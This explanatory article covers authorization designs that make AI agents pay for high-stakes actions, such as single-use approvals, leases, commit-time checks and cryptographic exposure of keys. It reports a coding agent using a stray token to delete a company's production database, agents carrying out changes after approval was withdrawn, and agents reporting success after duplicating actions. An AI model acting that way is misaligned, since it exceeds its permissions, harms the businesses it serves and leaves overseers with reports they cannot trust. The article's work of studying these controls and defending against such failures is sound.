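# Self-limiting designs that make an AI system bear costs of its own high-stakes actions

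## What it means for an action to cost the actor

An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to do things such as edit files, send payments or delete a company's database. Self-limiting designs attach a cost to its high-stakes actions, which are those that could cause large or hard-to-undo harm. To take such an action, the agent must use up something it needs, such as a single-use approval, money or its permission to act later. The idea has no single founding text. AI researchers draw on computer security for permissions that run out, cryptography for keys that become exposed if overused, and economics for research on fines and forfeited bonds, which long predates AI agents.

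On April 24, 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database (the live one, with the customers' data in it) of PocketOS, a small company that runs a platform for rental businesses. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and the deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, tells the story from Railway's side. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated. It found a token, the piece of data that proves a permission, in a file on the user's machine, and sent it along with a delete command. The token was long-lived and covered everything in the account. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours before making them final, but its programming interface ran them at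 once. (Railway has since put the same delay on both.)

The call did not use up the token, and the agent could have sent another one straight afterwards. A company that wants deletion to cost something has at least four ways to arrange it:

- The agent needs an approval, a recorded permission to carry out one stated action, and the approval works once. A person agrees to the deletion of one named database; the host checks the approval, deletes the database and voids the approval.
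- The agent's authority expires. Its token stops working after, say, fifteen minutes, and it has to ask for a new one.
- The operator, meaning the person or company that deploys the agent and answers for it, hands over a $5,000 deposit and forfeits it if a deletion turns out to be wrongful.
- A deletion costs the agent future authority, which is what it will still be allowed to do later. After deleting anything in production, it can only read data for the next month.

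Expiry fits this list slightly awkwardly because the token runs out with time, whether or not the agent deletes anything. Within the token's fifteen minutes, deleting forty databases uses up no more of it than deleting one. Expiry still forces the agent to come back and ask, and a designer can tie it to the action by ending the session as soon as a deletion goes through.

### How agents hold credentials and call tools

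A language model only produces text, so other software has to carry out actions such as deleting a file. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's tools into retrieval tools, which read files or search the web, and execution tools, which write files, send emails or run commands. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), the model receives a list of tool definitions and writes a structured request that names a tool and fills in the arguments. The surrounding program executes the request and returns the result to the model, which then decides what to do next. In the paper's words, "the model proposes", and the system still has to decide whether to allow the action. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls the component that intercepts the request and enforces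 that decision a policy enforcement point. Any design that counts, prices or voids permissions needs such a checkpoint.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is the dominant open standard for connecting tools to agents. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools to any compatible agent. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) counted 177,436 public MCP tools and found that action tools, which change something, rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein estimates use from downloads, so the percentages reflect what people install, not how often agents call the tools.

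*Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) makes checking credentials optional. A web-based server that follows the specification requires a bearer token, which anyone holding it can use, with every request and must reject expired tokens. Servers on the user's own machine read their credentials from that machine's settings. The protocol's rules for tools (Model Context Protocol, 2026) recommend that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but they let developers design the interaction however they like.

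Authentication is looser in practice than in the specification. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 live servers on the internet, 40.55% of which required no credential. Another 29% relied on a fixed token or API key, which is in effect a long-lived password for programs, and 30.45% used OAuth, a standard that lets users grant an application limited access to their accounts. Most of the open servers they sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, but one gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 customer records.

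OAuth is the best of these options, but it fits agents badly. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that OAuth assumes a person who consents on the spot and one application talking to one service. An agent may act long after the person has left and chain several services together. Developers who apply OAuth unchanged end up either letting the agent replay the user's own token or giving it a broad fixed key. Even a properly narrow OAuth permission is coarse. Surapani and colleagues note that a permission to send email does not specify the recipient or the task.

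An agent gives up nothing by using an ordinary token or key, whether for its first deletion or its thousandth. Two newer arrangements make it easier to change that. With just-in-time permissions, the system issues authority only when a specific action calls for it. With a vault, a separate program keeps the real credential and gives the agent only a reference to it, so a token no longer has to be left on disk. Neither is a settled standard. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency, was still open for public comment in the spring of 2026.

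### Limits and charges

Some of these designs restrict what an agent can do, and others only give it a reason to hold back. The difference matters a lot when nobody is sure what the agent wants.

A limit holds regardless of what the agent wants. If the host grants three deletions, each of data worth at most $10,000, the total loss from deletions cannot exceed $30,000. This is true whether the agent is careful, confused, or controlled by an attacker, and the company does not have to know which.

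A charge is a loss attached to an action, and it deters only an actor that minds the loss. If a wrongful deletion leads to forfeiture of the $5,000 deposit half the time, the deletion costs the actor $2,500 on average. That would deter an actor that stands to gain $2,000 from the deletion, but not one that stands to gain $3,000. The charge does not limit the harm, since the actor could destroy a million dollars' worth of data to gain that $3,000.

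Limits also rest on assumptions. The $30,000 figure is right only if somebody valued the databases correctly, the host counts correctly, and the agent has no other way to delete things. The last assumption failed at PocketOS, where the 48-hour delay covered deletions made through the dashboard but the agent used the programming interface. The remedy, which security engineers call complete mediation, is to check every attempted access at the point of use. If each deletion is capped at $10,000 but the number of deletions is not, an agent can also destroy a large database in small pieces. Dividing a large action into small ones that cost less in total is called splitting, and existing defenses against it are limited. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and concluded that the two main unresolved gaps in agent authorization are bounds on the combined effect of permitted actions and enforcement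 while the agent is running.

The same mechanism can both limit an agent's actions and make them costly to the agent. Giving an agent only three deletion approvals caps the loss, and it also makes each deletion costly, because an agent that uses one approval on tidying up has two left for when it needs them. Restricting an agent to read-only access for a month after a deletion prevents further deletions that month, whatever the agent's goals, but it discourages the first deletion only if the agent takes the next month into account when deciding.

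### When a charge deters

The condition behind the $2,500 figure is short. A risk-neutral actor proceeds when

*G* > *p*(*S* + *V*)

Here *G* is what the actor gains from the action, *p* is the chance that the actor is charged, *S* is the deposit it would forfeit, and *V* is the value to it of the future authority it would lose. A risk-neutral actor treats a one-half chance of losing $5,000 exactly like a certain loss of $2,500. Proceeding is worth *G* − *p*(*S* + *V*) on average and holding back is worth nothing, so the actor proceeds when *G* is greater than *p*(*S* + *V*). In the example, *V* is zero and the threshold is $2,500. If the actor also stood to lose future authority worth $20,000 to it, the threshold would rise to $12,500.

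The chance *p* is the product of several probabilities. If the host notices 80% of wrongful deletions and a judge upholds 75% of those cases, *p* is 0.6, or lower if the host sometimes fails to collect. The value *V* depends on how much longer the actor expects to operate. An agent that will be shut down tonight has little authority left to lose, however broad its permissions were. The condition assumes that the actor keeps its gain even if it has to pay. If the charge takes the gain away too, the actor proceeds only when (1 − *p*)*G* > *p*(*S* + *V*), and the threshold in the $5,000 example doubles from $2,500 to $5,000.

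The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offense if its expected utility exceeds what the person could get from doing something else. Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, apply this to a worker who has posted a bond. A worker caught shirking forfeits the bond *b* and the wage *w*, and takes another job at a lower or equal wage *r*. Their condition for honest work rearranges to

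gain from shirking ≤ *p*(*b* + *w* − *r*)

which has the same form, with the bond as the deposit and the extra pay *w* − *r* as the value of keeping the job.

Taken literally, the formula implies that an employer should hardly monitor anyone and should demand enormous bonds. Doubling the penalty deters exactly as much as doubling the chance of detection, and penalties are cheaper than inspectors. If the chance of detection is one in a thousand, deterring a $2,500 gain takes a $2.5 million deposit. Real firms do nothing like this and spend heavily on monitoring instead. Dickens and colleagues thought the most plausible reasons were legal restrictions on penalty clauses and the damage that harsh punishment does to morale. They also considered that workers may not have the cash, and that a firm holding a large bond has an incentive to falsely accuse a worker of shirking and keep the money.

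The concern about morale may not apply to software, but the last two problems do: an agent usually has no money of its own, and somebody has to hold the deposit. An older objection, from the economist George Stigler, is that a thief who faces execution for stealing $10 might as well steal $10,000. Similarly, if an agent loses its whole deposit after one wrongful deletion, the deposit no longer deters a second.

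### Questions to ask of any such design

Five questions bring out most of the differences between one design and another.

1. What does the action use up? If the agent can get a new approval from an automatic system whenever it asks, the old one was never scarce and spending it cost nothing.
2. Who loses it? When the operator posts the $5,000, the deterrence condition applies to the operator and not to the agent. That can still do some good, since an operator with money at stake has a reason to give the agent a narrower token.
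3. Who measures the harm? Somebody has to put a figure on a database, ideally before it is gone, and an agent that supplies the figure can lower its own bill. Even afterwards the figure can be in dispute. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, while Abdelwahab reports that Railway recovered the database and the customer has all its data back.
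4. Who enforces the charge? A holder that keeps forfeited deposits profits from finding fault. Sending the money to charity does not fully cure this, as Dickens and colleagues observe, because the holder can still extract favors by threatening to forfeit it.
5. Does the charge fall on every drastic action, or only on mistaken ones?

The fifth question involves a trade-off between charging for every deletion and charging only for mistakes. A charge on every deletion is easy to administer, because the host only has to detect the deletion, but it also discourages proper deletions, such as removing a customer's records at their request. A charge on mistakes alone avoids that but needs a judge, and judges make errors. If the judge wrongly penalizes a proper deletion with probability *q*, misconduct is profitable whenever the extra gain from it exceeds (*p* − *q*)(*S* + *V*), because behaving well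 no longer guarantees that the actor keeps its deposit. With the $5,000 deposit, *p* at one half and *q* at one tenth, the threshold falls from $2,500 to $2,000. The actor will also skip any proper deletion worth less than $500 to it.

Charging only for mistakes has a further difficulty, which the PocketOS case illustrates. Deterrence depends on the actor's own estimate of the chance of a charge. By Abdelwahab's account, the agent took deletion to be a reasonable step towards a fix. An agent that is sure it is right puts *p* near zero, so the size of the deposit hardly matters unless the prospect of losing it prompts the agent to check first. A charge on every deletion would still affect such an agent if it minds the loss, and a limit would hold even if it does not.

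## Approvals that work once or expire

The agent at PocketOS held a long-lived token that it could use any number of times. The obvious fixes are to make the token expire early or work only once. Computer scientists had designs for both long before AI agents existed. These fixes are harder than they look because the network between an agent and a service can lose a message at a bad moment, and the people who grant approvals can change their minds while the agent is still working.

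### Leases and consumable credentials

The standard design for a permission that expires is the lease, which Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed in *Leases* to keep workstations from using outdated copies of files stored on a central server. The server attaches a lease to each copy and, until the lease expires, doesn't change the file without the workstation's approval. In their example, a workstation runs the typesetting program LaTeX and gets a ten-second lease on the program file. If it runs LaTeX again five seconds later, it can use its copy without checking with the server. After ten seconds, it has to check again. Anyone installing a new version of LaTeX has to wait until every leaseholder approves or, if a leaseholder has crashed or lost its connection, until its lease expires.

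The expiry exists for that last case, since it lets the server regain control of the file without reaching the holder. Short leases keep the wait short, but the holder has to renew them more often. Using measurements from the V research system, Gray and Cheriton calculated that a ten-second lease on an unshared file cuts the checking traffic to 10% of what it would be with a check at every read. Longer leases hardly improve on that. The drawback is that a lease also restricts the server that grants it, which cannot take the right back early unless the holder agrees.

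Single-use approvals need a more complex mechanism than approvals that expire. In *Consumable Credentials in Logic-Based Access-Control Systems*, Bowers, Bauer and colleagues wanted a way to let someone open an office door only once. They were installing small computers in a university building so that people could unlock its doors with smartphones. To open a door, a phone has to prove from digitally signed statements that the door's policy allows the phone's owner in. In ordinary logic, a premise stays true however many proofs rely on it, so a permission to enter would never run out. They switched to linear logic, in which an inference uses up its premises, so a permission used in one proof is not available for the next.

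Logic cannot stop anyone from copying a digital file, though. Each single-use credential therefore names a ratifier, a server that counts the uses and must countersign each one. A countersignature is valid for only one proof, so copying it does not permit another use, and total uses across the system cannot exceed the ratifier's limit.

Bowers and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to define when a credential is used. If building a proof used up credentials, the software would quickly run out, because it tries many dead ends before finding a proof that works. If checking a proof used them up, the same proof could pass one check and fail a later one. They settled on a separate step between the two, in which either all the ratifiers record the use or none of them does. Otherwise a moviegoer could lose money on a show that had already sold out. The service may still refuse a finished proof,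 as when rain cancels a baseball game, and somebody then has to arrange a refund by other means. In *A Proof-Carrying File System with Revocable and Use-Once Certificates*, Morgenstern, Garg and Pfenning combined single use with revocation by checking a database for both whenever a program opens a file, and reported that the lookups added no significant overhead.

### A $500 transfer that happens twice

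An agent that has sent a payment often cannot tell whether it went through. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user has confirmed one transfer of $500. An issuing service creates a single-use token, the agent spends it, and the transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement is lost. The agent cannot distinguish this from a failed transfer, so it requests another token. The issuer sees that the first token is spent and creates a second one, which the agent also spends. The account has now lost $1,000, even though each token was used only once.

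The agent has reused the user's decision without reusing a token, which Xu and colleagues call semantic replay. This can happen without anyone misbehaving. They ran agents from three model families through 282 high-risk actions, with four kinds of uncertain outcome and three runs of each, for a total of 10,152 runs. The agents repeated an equivalent request in 4,036 runs, or 39.8%. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a delegation or restart. It varied much less between model families, from 36% to 44%, so switching families would not have helped much.

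The proposed remedy, CapLease, counts uses of the confirmation instead of uses of the token. When the user confirms, the system saves a durable record containing the exact action (whose authority it uses, the operation, its arguments and its target), the confirmation's identifier, and a budget for how many times the action may happen. The database can hold only one record for each combination of action and confirmation, so an agent that asks again gets the existing record, even in a new session.

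Each use in the budget then passes through three states:

1. **Issued.** The use is available, and the user can still withdraw it.
2. **Prepared.** Just before calling the bank, the system moves the use from issued to prepared in one indivisible step. If two copies of the agent try this at the same moment, only one succeeds. The use now has a fixed key, which travels with the transfer, and it is too late to withdraw the approval.
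3. **Committed.** The bank returns a receipt carrying the same key. The system checks the receipt and closes the use for good.

If the acknowledgement gets lost, the use stays in the prepared state. The system has no confirmation that the money moved, so it sends the same transfer again with the same key. A bank that recognizes the key returns the original result without paying a second time. An agent that delegates the job to another agent has to give up part of its own budget, so they cannot both spend it.

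Xu and colleagues prove a bound:

effects ≤ admissions ≤ issuances ≤ budget

An issuance makes a use available, an admission lets it through to the bank, and an effect is a completed transfer. The ban on duplicate records prevents issuances from exceeding the budget. The indivisible step prevents admissions from exceeding issuances, and the key prevents effects from exceeding admissions. With a budget of one, at most one $500 transfer goes out.

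### What the bound assumes

The system has to recognize when two differently worded requests are for the same action. Xu and colleagues tested this on 648 pairs of calls, half equivalent and half different. Matching rules written for each tool cut the share of equivalent calls mistaken for new ones from 13.9% to 0.9%, and never treated two different actions as the same.

Each user decision also has to keep a single identifier. If the confirmation screen reloads and generates a new identifier for the same click, the agent gets a new budget. A second confirmation by the user also gives the agent a new budget, as it should, so the design offers little protection when a user approves every request.

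The record must survive crashes and never return to an earlier version. As Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *ACRFence*, restoring saved state can revive a used approval unless the record of its use survives. (Some cryptographic signing keys enforce single use without such a record, because a second signature exposes them.)

Finally, the receiving service has to detect repeated requests. If it doesn't, CapLease still limits how many uses it admits, but a single admitted use can produce two transfers. Duplicates occurred in a control test with a service that ignored the keys.

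When these assumptions held, an ordinary single-use token system rejected the old token in all 4,036 repeat requests but issued a new one each time. CapLease issued none and still allowed every legitimate first action. A simpler version, which kept the same record on a server and gave the agent's side only a reference to it, did equally well, so the protection comes from the durable record and the token's format hardly matters. CapLease also produced no duplicates when the researchers killed and restarted its processes on 12,000 different schedules. Its bookkeeping took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

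The zeros are roughly what the proof predicts, so they are better evidence of the code's quality than of how CapLease would do in a messy company. CapLease relies on an earlier check to decide whether an action is allowed at all, and that check relies on accurate descriptions of the tools. In a more worrying test, the researchers put read-only labels on tools that change things, and the system carried out an unsafe action in 9,302 of 9,584 cases.

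### Why agents cannot just check before retrying

A careful agent might avoid paying twice by checking the account before it tries again. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested how well this works. Li built a sandbox of six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, broke the connections in twelve ways, and graded 25,930 runs with nine models against a hidden log of what had happened.

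Checking whether a request has already been carried out works well when the result is already visible. When the service had carried out the request and only its reply was lost, frontier models instructed to act exactly once checked first and duplicated the request in 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for weaker models. When the original request was still on its way, the same frontier models duplicated it in 56% of runs because they checked, found nothing, and sent it again. When the network itself delivered a request twice, the duplication rate was 74%.

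Li proves that an agent cannot solve the in-flight case on its own, however it is designed. Suppose a request times out and then either never runs or runs an hour later. Until that hour is up, the agent sees the same thing in both cases. If it gets the job done within ten minutes in the first case, it must have sent the request again, so it will also resend in the second case and the job will happen twice. The agent could wait instead, but it would need to know the longest possible delay, which few services publish.

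A key that lets the service recognize repeated requests prevents most duplicates. When Li's services accepted a key on every write, agents attached one in 98% of runs without further prompting, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the second. CapLease avoids both errors by generating the key itself. Agents can't be relied on to report the mistake, since they reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something.

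### Approvals withdrawn between the check and the act

An approval can also fail the first time an agent uses it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, gives the example of an agent that reads an approval to deploy software and prepares the deployment. The owner withdraws the approval before the agent sends the deployment, but the receiving service confirms that the software and its destination are unchanged and deploys it. Security engineers call this kind of gap "time-of-check to time-of-use." Agents widen it because they may plan, test and delegate for a long time after reading an approval.

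Checking an approval again just before acting shortens the gap between the check and the action but doesn't close it. In Santos-Grueiro's tests with separate approval and ticket services, an extra check by the client caught approvals the owner had already withdrawn but missed those the owner withdrew just after the check. Closing the gap requires making the check and the action one indivisible operation, which only the service that carries out the action can do.

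Santos-Grueiro calls this requirement commit-time authorization. When the effect becomes permanent, at least one complete and current justification must exist for exactly that effect. A justification includes an approval that is still in force and matches the requested action. Depending on the policy, it may also require that certain facts are still true, that earlier steps are finished, and that the route by which the request arrives is still permitted.

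The word "complete" rules out combining parts of different justifications. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves on to version 8, and a second manager approves the change for that version but then withdraws the approval. A service that checks each fact separately finds a live approval (the first) and an approval for the current version (the second), so it makes the change. Commit-time authorization rejects the change because no live approval covers version 8.

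CommitGate is Santos-Grueiro's implementation. It sits in front of the receiving service and picks out a complete justification, and the service checks again as it makes the change. If one system holds both the approvals and the data, it can lock them together for an instant. Often, however, the approvals live in a different system, and the receiving service cannot lock somebody else's database. In that case:

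1. The approval service checks that the approval is still live and issues a reservation, which is a single-use grant for one exact effect on one exact version of the data, with an expiry time and a unique number.
2. The receiving service checks that the reservation matches the request, has not expired and has not been used before.
3. In the same database transaction, it makes the change and records the number as used. Either both happen or neither does.

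The reservation has the same drawback as a lease. If the owner withdraws the approval after step 1, the agent can still use the reservation until it expires, plus a small allowance for differences between the two systems' clocks. With a ten-second reservation, the owner could be unable to stop the action for up to about ten seconds. Santos-Grueiro tested withdrawals during that window only in simulated time, so there is little evidence of how this works in practice.

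### How often approvals go wrong

Evidence from real products comes from 17 security advisories, the notices that vendors publish about flaws, covering Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, nothing had changed since the approval, but the product did something the approval did not cover. One dialog, for example, showed the user a command but hid its arguments. In the other five, the product kept relying on an approval after something had changed. For example, a user approved running a script, somebody rewrote it, and the product ran the new contents under the old approval. Making that approval single-use would not have helped, because the script changed before the approval was first used. The vendors have fixed the flaws in all 17 advisories. Because 13 of the advisories concern OpenClaw, they show that the problem is real but not how common it is.

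Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice when an approval no longer holds. Five models worked on 18 tasks that changed records on local services. Their instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The agent got either no signal, a plain notice, or a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how many runs ended with the agent finishing the task by making an unauthorized change when the receiving service had no check.

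| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

(The totals for Fable are smaller because its provider refused some of the requests.)

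The stronger models almost always respected a withdrawal when notified of it, but they were much worse at detecting one themselves. Only GPT regularly used the status tool, in 34 of its 36 runs, and its unauthorized changes fell from 25 to 2. The failures in the first column are less serious than they look, because an agent that gets no signal often can't detect a withdrawal. But for 14 of the 36 changes, the agent's ordinary reading tools would have revealed the problem, and GPT still went ahead in 8 of those and Sonnet in 9. Qwen's poor result with a notice is mostly due to timing. In 12 of the 15 runs, it had sent the change in the same step as the preparation, before any notice could arrive.

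Some software gives the model no chance to stop an action once a person has approved it. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, pauses for approval and then carries out the action without rechecking the data. In 23 runs where the owner changed something during that pause, LangChain applied all 28 pending changes without valid authority. The model had no turn between the owner's change and the action, so even a perfectly obedient model could not have prevented this.

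The most realistic test used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The agents had to fix a real bug from the history of a software library, test the fix and publish it to production. In some runs, the owner quietly withdrew the production approval after the agent had read it. When the publishing service checked only that its files were as expected, GPT, Fable and Sonnet went on to publish in all 12 of those runs, with code that passed its tests. With CommitGate in place, the service blocked every such attempt and let through all 12 publications from runs where the approval still stood. After a refusal, the agents published to a staging area in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. The instructions named staging as the fallback, and it had its own approval, so this was the right thing to do. (Qwen and Gemma seldom got as far as publishing anything, so their runs say little either way.)

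A benchmark can score an unauthorized change as a success. Santos-Grueiro withdrew approvals in three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a standard test for agents. Four of the five models made the unauthorized change every time, and the official scorer gave them full marks. A developer who picks an agent by such scores would not learn about the unauthorized changes.

These checks add little delay. Checking, reserving and making the change took about 47 to 57 milliseconds in total, and CommitGate accounted for less than one millisecond of that on average. That figure comes from a comparison with a simpler program enforcing the same rules, so it measures only the time added by CommitGate's general-purpose logic. A service that currently checks nothing would have to add most of the sequence, which is still short compared with the time a language model takes to write a request.

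### The cost to retries and urgent work

The more serious drawback is that these designs refuse or delay legitimate work. A retry with the same key is safe, and CapLease allows it. The problem arises when the agent tries to abandon the first attempt and do something different, such as paying from another account because the first bank has not responded. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) addresses this case by keeping the original approval tied up for as long as the outcome is unknown. It permits one replacement, and only after there is trusted evidence that the first attempt had no effect and a block is in place to stop that attempt from arriving late. In 80 test sequences of cancellations, crashes and replacements with two outside providers, including the payments company Stripe, it produced no duplicates. If a provider cannot support such guarantees, the approval stays tied up and the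 system allows neither an automatic retry nor a replacement.

Not retrying an action after getting no reply is the safe choice for a bank transfer, but it may be a terrible one for an urgent message. If a hospital's agent sends an alert about a patient and gets no reply, two alerts are much better than none. An operator has to decide for each kind of action whether a duplicate or an omission is worse, and single-use approvals only suit actions where a duplicate is worse.

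Binding an approval to an exact action can also keep agents from completing legitimate tasks. In its strictest setting, which allowed only the exact actions on a list the user had approved, AID-Guard lowered the completion rate for legitimate tasks by 35.4 to 43.8 percentage points. Agents often cannot predict exactly which actions they will need to take. In a separate comparison, agents completed nine or ten more legitimate tasks under a looser setting than under the exact single-use one, with no unsafe effects in 864 runs. Most operators would probably end up using looser settings, and they would then have weaker guarantees than the proofs suggest.

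Expiry times can also be too short. With sixteen workers sharing one client program, Santos-Grueiro found that almost all reservations expired under a 100-millisecond limit, because the client typically took 342 milliseconds to use them. Giving each worker its own process raised the completion rate above 95%. No expiry time helped when all sixteen workers tried to change the same record. The first change created a new version, which made the other fifteen reservations obsolete, so one in sixteen succeeded and the rest had to start again. All five models tested as agents ran into the same problem on their own when they at some point bundled two changes to one ticket, and the first change made the approval for the second out of date.

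Urgent work suffers most when a person has to renew the approval. In Li's sandbox, the simulated on-call engineer takes 15 minutes to answer, which is fine for an invoice but far too slow for an agent trying to stop an outage. If the approval service is down, no action that needs its approval can go ahead. Letting approvals last longer helps with both problems, but it also gives an agent more time to do damage under a stale approval.

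Where a safer fallback exists, it is better to approve it in advance. The OpenHands agents could keep working after losing production access because staging had its own approval. An operator could also approve "switch the service to read-only" ahead of time but still require a fresh approval for deleting anything. Telling the agent why it was refused also helps. On 100 tasks in which Xu and colleagues attacked the agent, the number completed safely rose from 9 to 37 when refusals came with structured feedback, and to 55 when the agent also used the reasons to replan.

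### One valid use can be enough

All of these designs are limits, in the sense used in the first section. CapLease caps how many times an approved action can happen, and commit-time authorization makes sure that the approval is still valid and covers the action. Neither caps the harm that a single use can do, so an approval that works only once could still allow a transfer of a company's entire balance.

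A single-use approval for deleting the PocketOS database would have permitted the same deletion. The benefit would have come earlier, when the agent had to ask for approval and a person had the chance to read the database's name. That benefit depends largely on whether the person reads it, which none of these experiments measured. The designs also don't prevent an agent from splitting a large deletion into forty small ones, because each would get its own confirmation and its own budget.

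These approvals also do little to deter the agent from using them. An approval to delete one named database is good for nothing else, so the agent loses almost nothing by using it, and *V* in the deterrence condition, the value of the lost authority, is close to zero. An approval is worth saving only if it has several possible uses, like the three general deletion approvals in the first section. But general approvals limit the agent less, because the agent chooses which databases to delete and the person who approved the deletions never sees the names.

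## Signing keys that are exposed or destroyed by overuse

The single-use approvals in the last section depend on a server that records which approvals an agent has used. Cryptographers have found designs that don't need that record. In some, a second use reveals the actor's own secret, and in others the first use destroys the key. Exposure penalizes a second use, but the actor can still go ahead and accept the loss, whereas destruction prevents a second use. Exposure works on ordinary computers today, while destruction needs special hardware or a quantum computer.

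### Signatures and coins that give their owner away

A digital signature is a piece of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. In *Constructing Digital Signatures from a One Way Function*, Leslie Lamport recalls proposing the first such scheme to Whitfield Diffie in a Berkeley coffee house around 1975.

Lamport's one-time signature scheme relies on a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. In a typical modern version, the signer picks 256 pairs of random numbers, keeps them secret, and publishes the function's output for all 512. To sign a message, the signer first condenses it into a 256-bit fingerprint called a hash. For each bit of the hash, the signer reveals one number from the corresponding pair, the first if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. Anyone can check the signature by running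 the revealed numbers through the function and comparing the results with the published ones.

After one signature, a forger can reuse the revealed numbers only for a message with the same hash. A second signature gives the forger both numbers at every position where the two hashes differ, which is about 128 of the 256 bits. The forger still has to find a message whose hash matches the other 128 bits, which is infeasible. After four signatures, only about 32 bits still have to match, and a laptop could find a suitable message in minutes by trying about four billion.

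Nothing stops the signer from signing again, and the damage builds up gradually. A signer who needs many signatures can put many one-time keys under a single public key, but the signing software must then track which ones it has used. As with used approvals, restoring a backup can roll back that record.

Chaum, Fiat and Naor (1990), in *Untraceable Electronic Cash*, deliberately used exposure to punish people who copy digital coins. Their scheme spares shops the expense of calling the bank at every sale to check for copies. Customers stay anonymous unless they spend a coin twice, which reveals their account number to the bank.

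The scheme splits the customer's account number into two parts, neither of which reveals anything on its own. Suppose the number is 0110 in binary. The customer picks a random number, say 1011, and compares the two bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, which gives 1101. Comparing 1011 with 1101 in the same way gives back 0110. A coin contains many such pairs, each made with a fresh random number. When the customer spends the coin, the shop sends a random string of bits that determines which part of each pair the customer must reveal. If the customer spends the same coin at a second shop, that shop will almost certainly send a different string, so the customer has to reveal the other part of at least one pair. When both shops deposit the coin, the bank combines the two parts and recovers the account number. With 20 pairs, a customer who spends a coin twice escapes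 detection only if the two strings are the same, which happens about once in a million times.

The bank must also make sure that the coin contains the real account number without seeing it, so the customer prepares twice as many pairs as the coin needs. The bank inspects a random half and signs the rest unseen.

Chaum and colleagues found weaknesses in their own basic scheme. A customer could tell a dishonest second shop exactly what happened at the first, and both shops would then send the bank identical records. The bank would know that one of them was lying but not which, and could not trace the customer. Giving every shop its own fixed string, well separated from all the others, prevents this. The bank could also frame an innocent customer, so a later version has customers sign the contents of their coins. Even then, the bank learns of the fraud only after the second shop has handed over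 the goods, and it still has to collect the money.

### Two points on a line

A rate-limiting nullifier attaches the loss more directly, by exposing a secret that controls a deposit. Its developers designed it for anonymous networks such as group chats, where nobody can ban a spammer by name. According to Rate-Limiting Nullifier's *Technical side of RLN*, each member picks a secret, publishes its hash and puts down a deposit. The secret fixes where a straight line starts:

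*y* = secret + slope × *x*

Every message reveals one point on the line. The software hashes the message to get *x* and then computes *y*. Suppose the secret is 7, the slope is 3, and all arithmetic is modulo 11, so only the remainder after dividing by 11 counts. A message with *x* = 2 gives 7 + 3 × 2 = 13, which leaves a remainder of 2, so it reveals the point (2, 2). That point alone gives no information about the secret, because for each of the eleven possible secrets, exactly one line passes through the point.

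A second message with *x* = 5 gives 7 + 15 = 22, which leaves 0, and reveals (5, 0). Now anyone can work backwards:

1. Between the two points, *x* rises by 3 and *y* falls by 2, so 3 × slope = −2, which is the same as 9 modulo 11. The slope is therefore 3.
2. At the first point, secret + 3 × 2 = 2, so the secret is −4, which is 7 modulo 11.

Real systems do the same with a modulus of roughly 77 digits, so guessing is hopeless.

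The slope has to change, or a member could send only one message ever. The software computes it by hashing the secret together with the current time period and a message counter. If the limit is three messages an hour, the counter can be 0, 1 or 2, and each value gives a separate line. A fourth message has to reuse a counter value, which puts a second point on one of the three lines. Each message also carries a zero-knowledge proof that the sender is a registered member, that the point lies on the right line and that the counter is within the limit. The proof reveals nothing else. The message also includes a hash of the slope, called the nullifier. Two messages with the same nullifier use the same line, so observers can spot overuse without testing every pair of messages.

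In *ZK API Usage Credits*, Crapis and Buterin adapt this to paying for AI models anonymously. In one example, a user deposits $100 and makes 500 queries, which the provider cannot link to the user or to each other. Every query uses a numbered ticket with its own line, and spending one ticket on two different queries exposes the user's secret. The user also has to prove that the deposit, plus any refunds for queries that cost less than their maximum price, covers all the tickets so far. This limits the number of queries, since no valid proof exists once the money runs out.

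### Taking the deposit

A smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain, holds the deposits and pays them out by fixed rules. In the example, it stores the hash of 7. Anyone who has seen both points can submit 7, show that its hash matches and take the deposit. This automatic forfeiture, known as slashing, doesn't require a judge or knowledge of the member's identity.

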